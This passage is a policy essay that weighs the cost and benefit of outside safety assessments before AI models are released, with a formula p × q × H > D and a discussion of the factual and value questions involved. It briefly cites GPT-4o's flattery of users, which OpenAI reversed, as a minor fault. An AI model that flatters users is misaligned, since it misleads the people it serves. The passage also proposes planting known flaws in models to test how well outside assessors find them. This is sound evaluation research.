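A simple calculation helps separate the factual disagreements from the others. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a serious harm if released without an outside assessment, and *q* the chance that the assessment would prevent it. Let *H* be the size of the harm and *D* the total cost of the assessment, including delay. On this reckoning, the assessment is worthwhile if:

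*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*

If the chance of harm is one in 1,000 and an assessment would prevent half of such harms, the assessment is worthwhile only when the harm would be more than 2,000 times as great as the burden of assessing. An attack that kills thousands of people could easily be that harmful, but a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI reversed in days, probably isn't.

Tests can supply part of *p* by showing what a model can do and how well its safeguards withstand a given attack. Studies of assessors could supply part of *q*. For example, a developer could plant a known flaw in a model and see how often outside teams find it within five, ten or 20 working days. The results would also help determine how long a review needs to be. Repeated comparisons of American and Chinese models can measure the lead that a delay would put at risk, and records of past assessments can show what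 they cost small companies.

Other questions are factual, but no test of a model can answer them. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a future government would misuse a licensing power, or whether China would slow down if the United States did. People have to judge these from history and from how the institutions work.

People's values affect what figures they put on *H* and *D*, and whether they are willing to put figures on them at all. One person may count a month's delay to a useful medical tool as lives lost, while another gives a small chance of catastrophe more weight than its expected harm would suggest. Some people reject the calculation altogether, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it and are not the ones who profit from the release. They could accept every test result and still want an elected government to make the decision, while others who accept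 the same results could trust the company more.

Where to place the burden of proof is also a question of values. Better tests will reduce the number of doubtful cases, but a legislature still has to decide whether a model may be released when the evidence is inconclusive.
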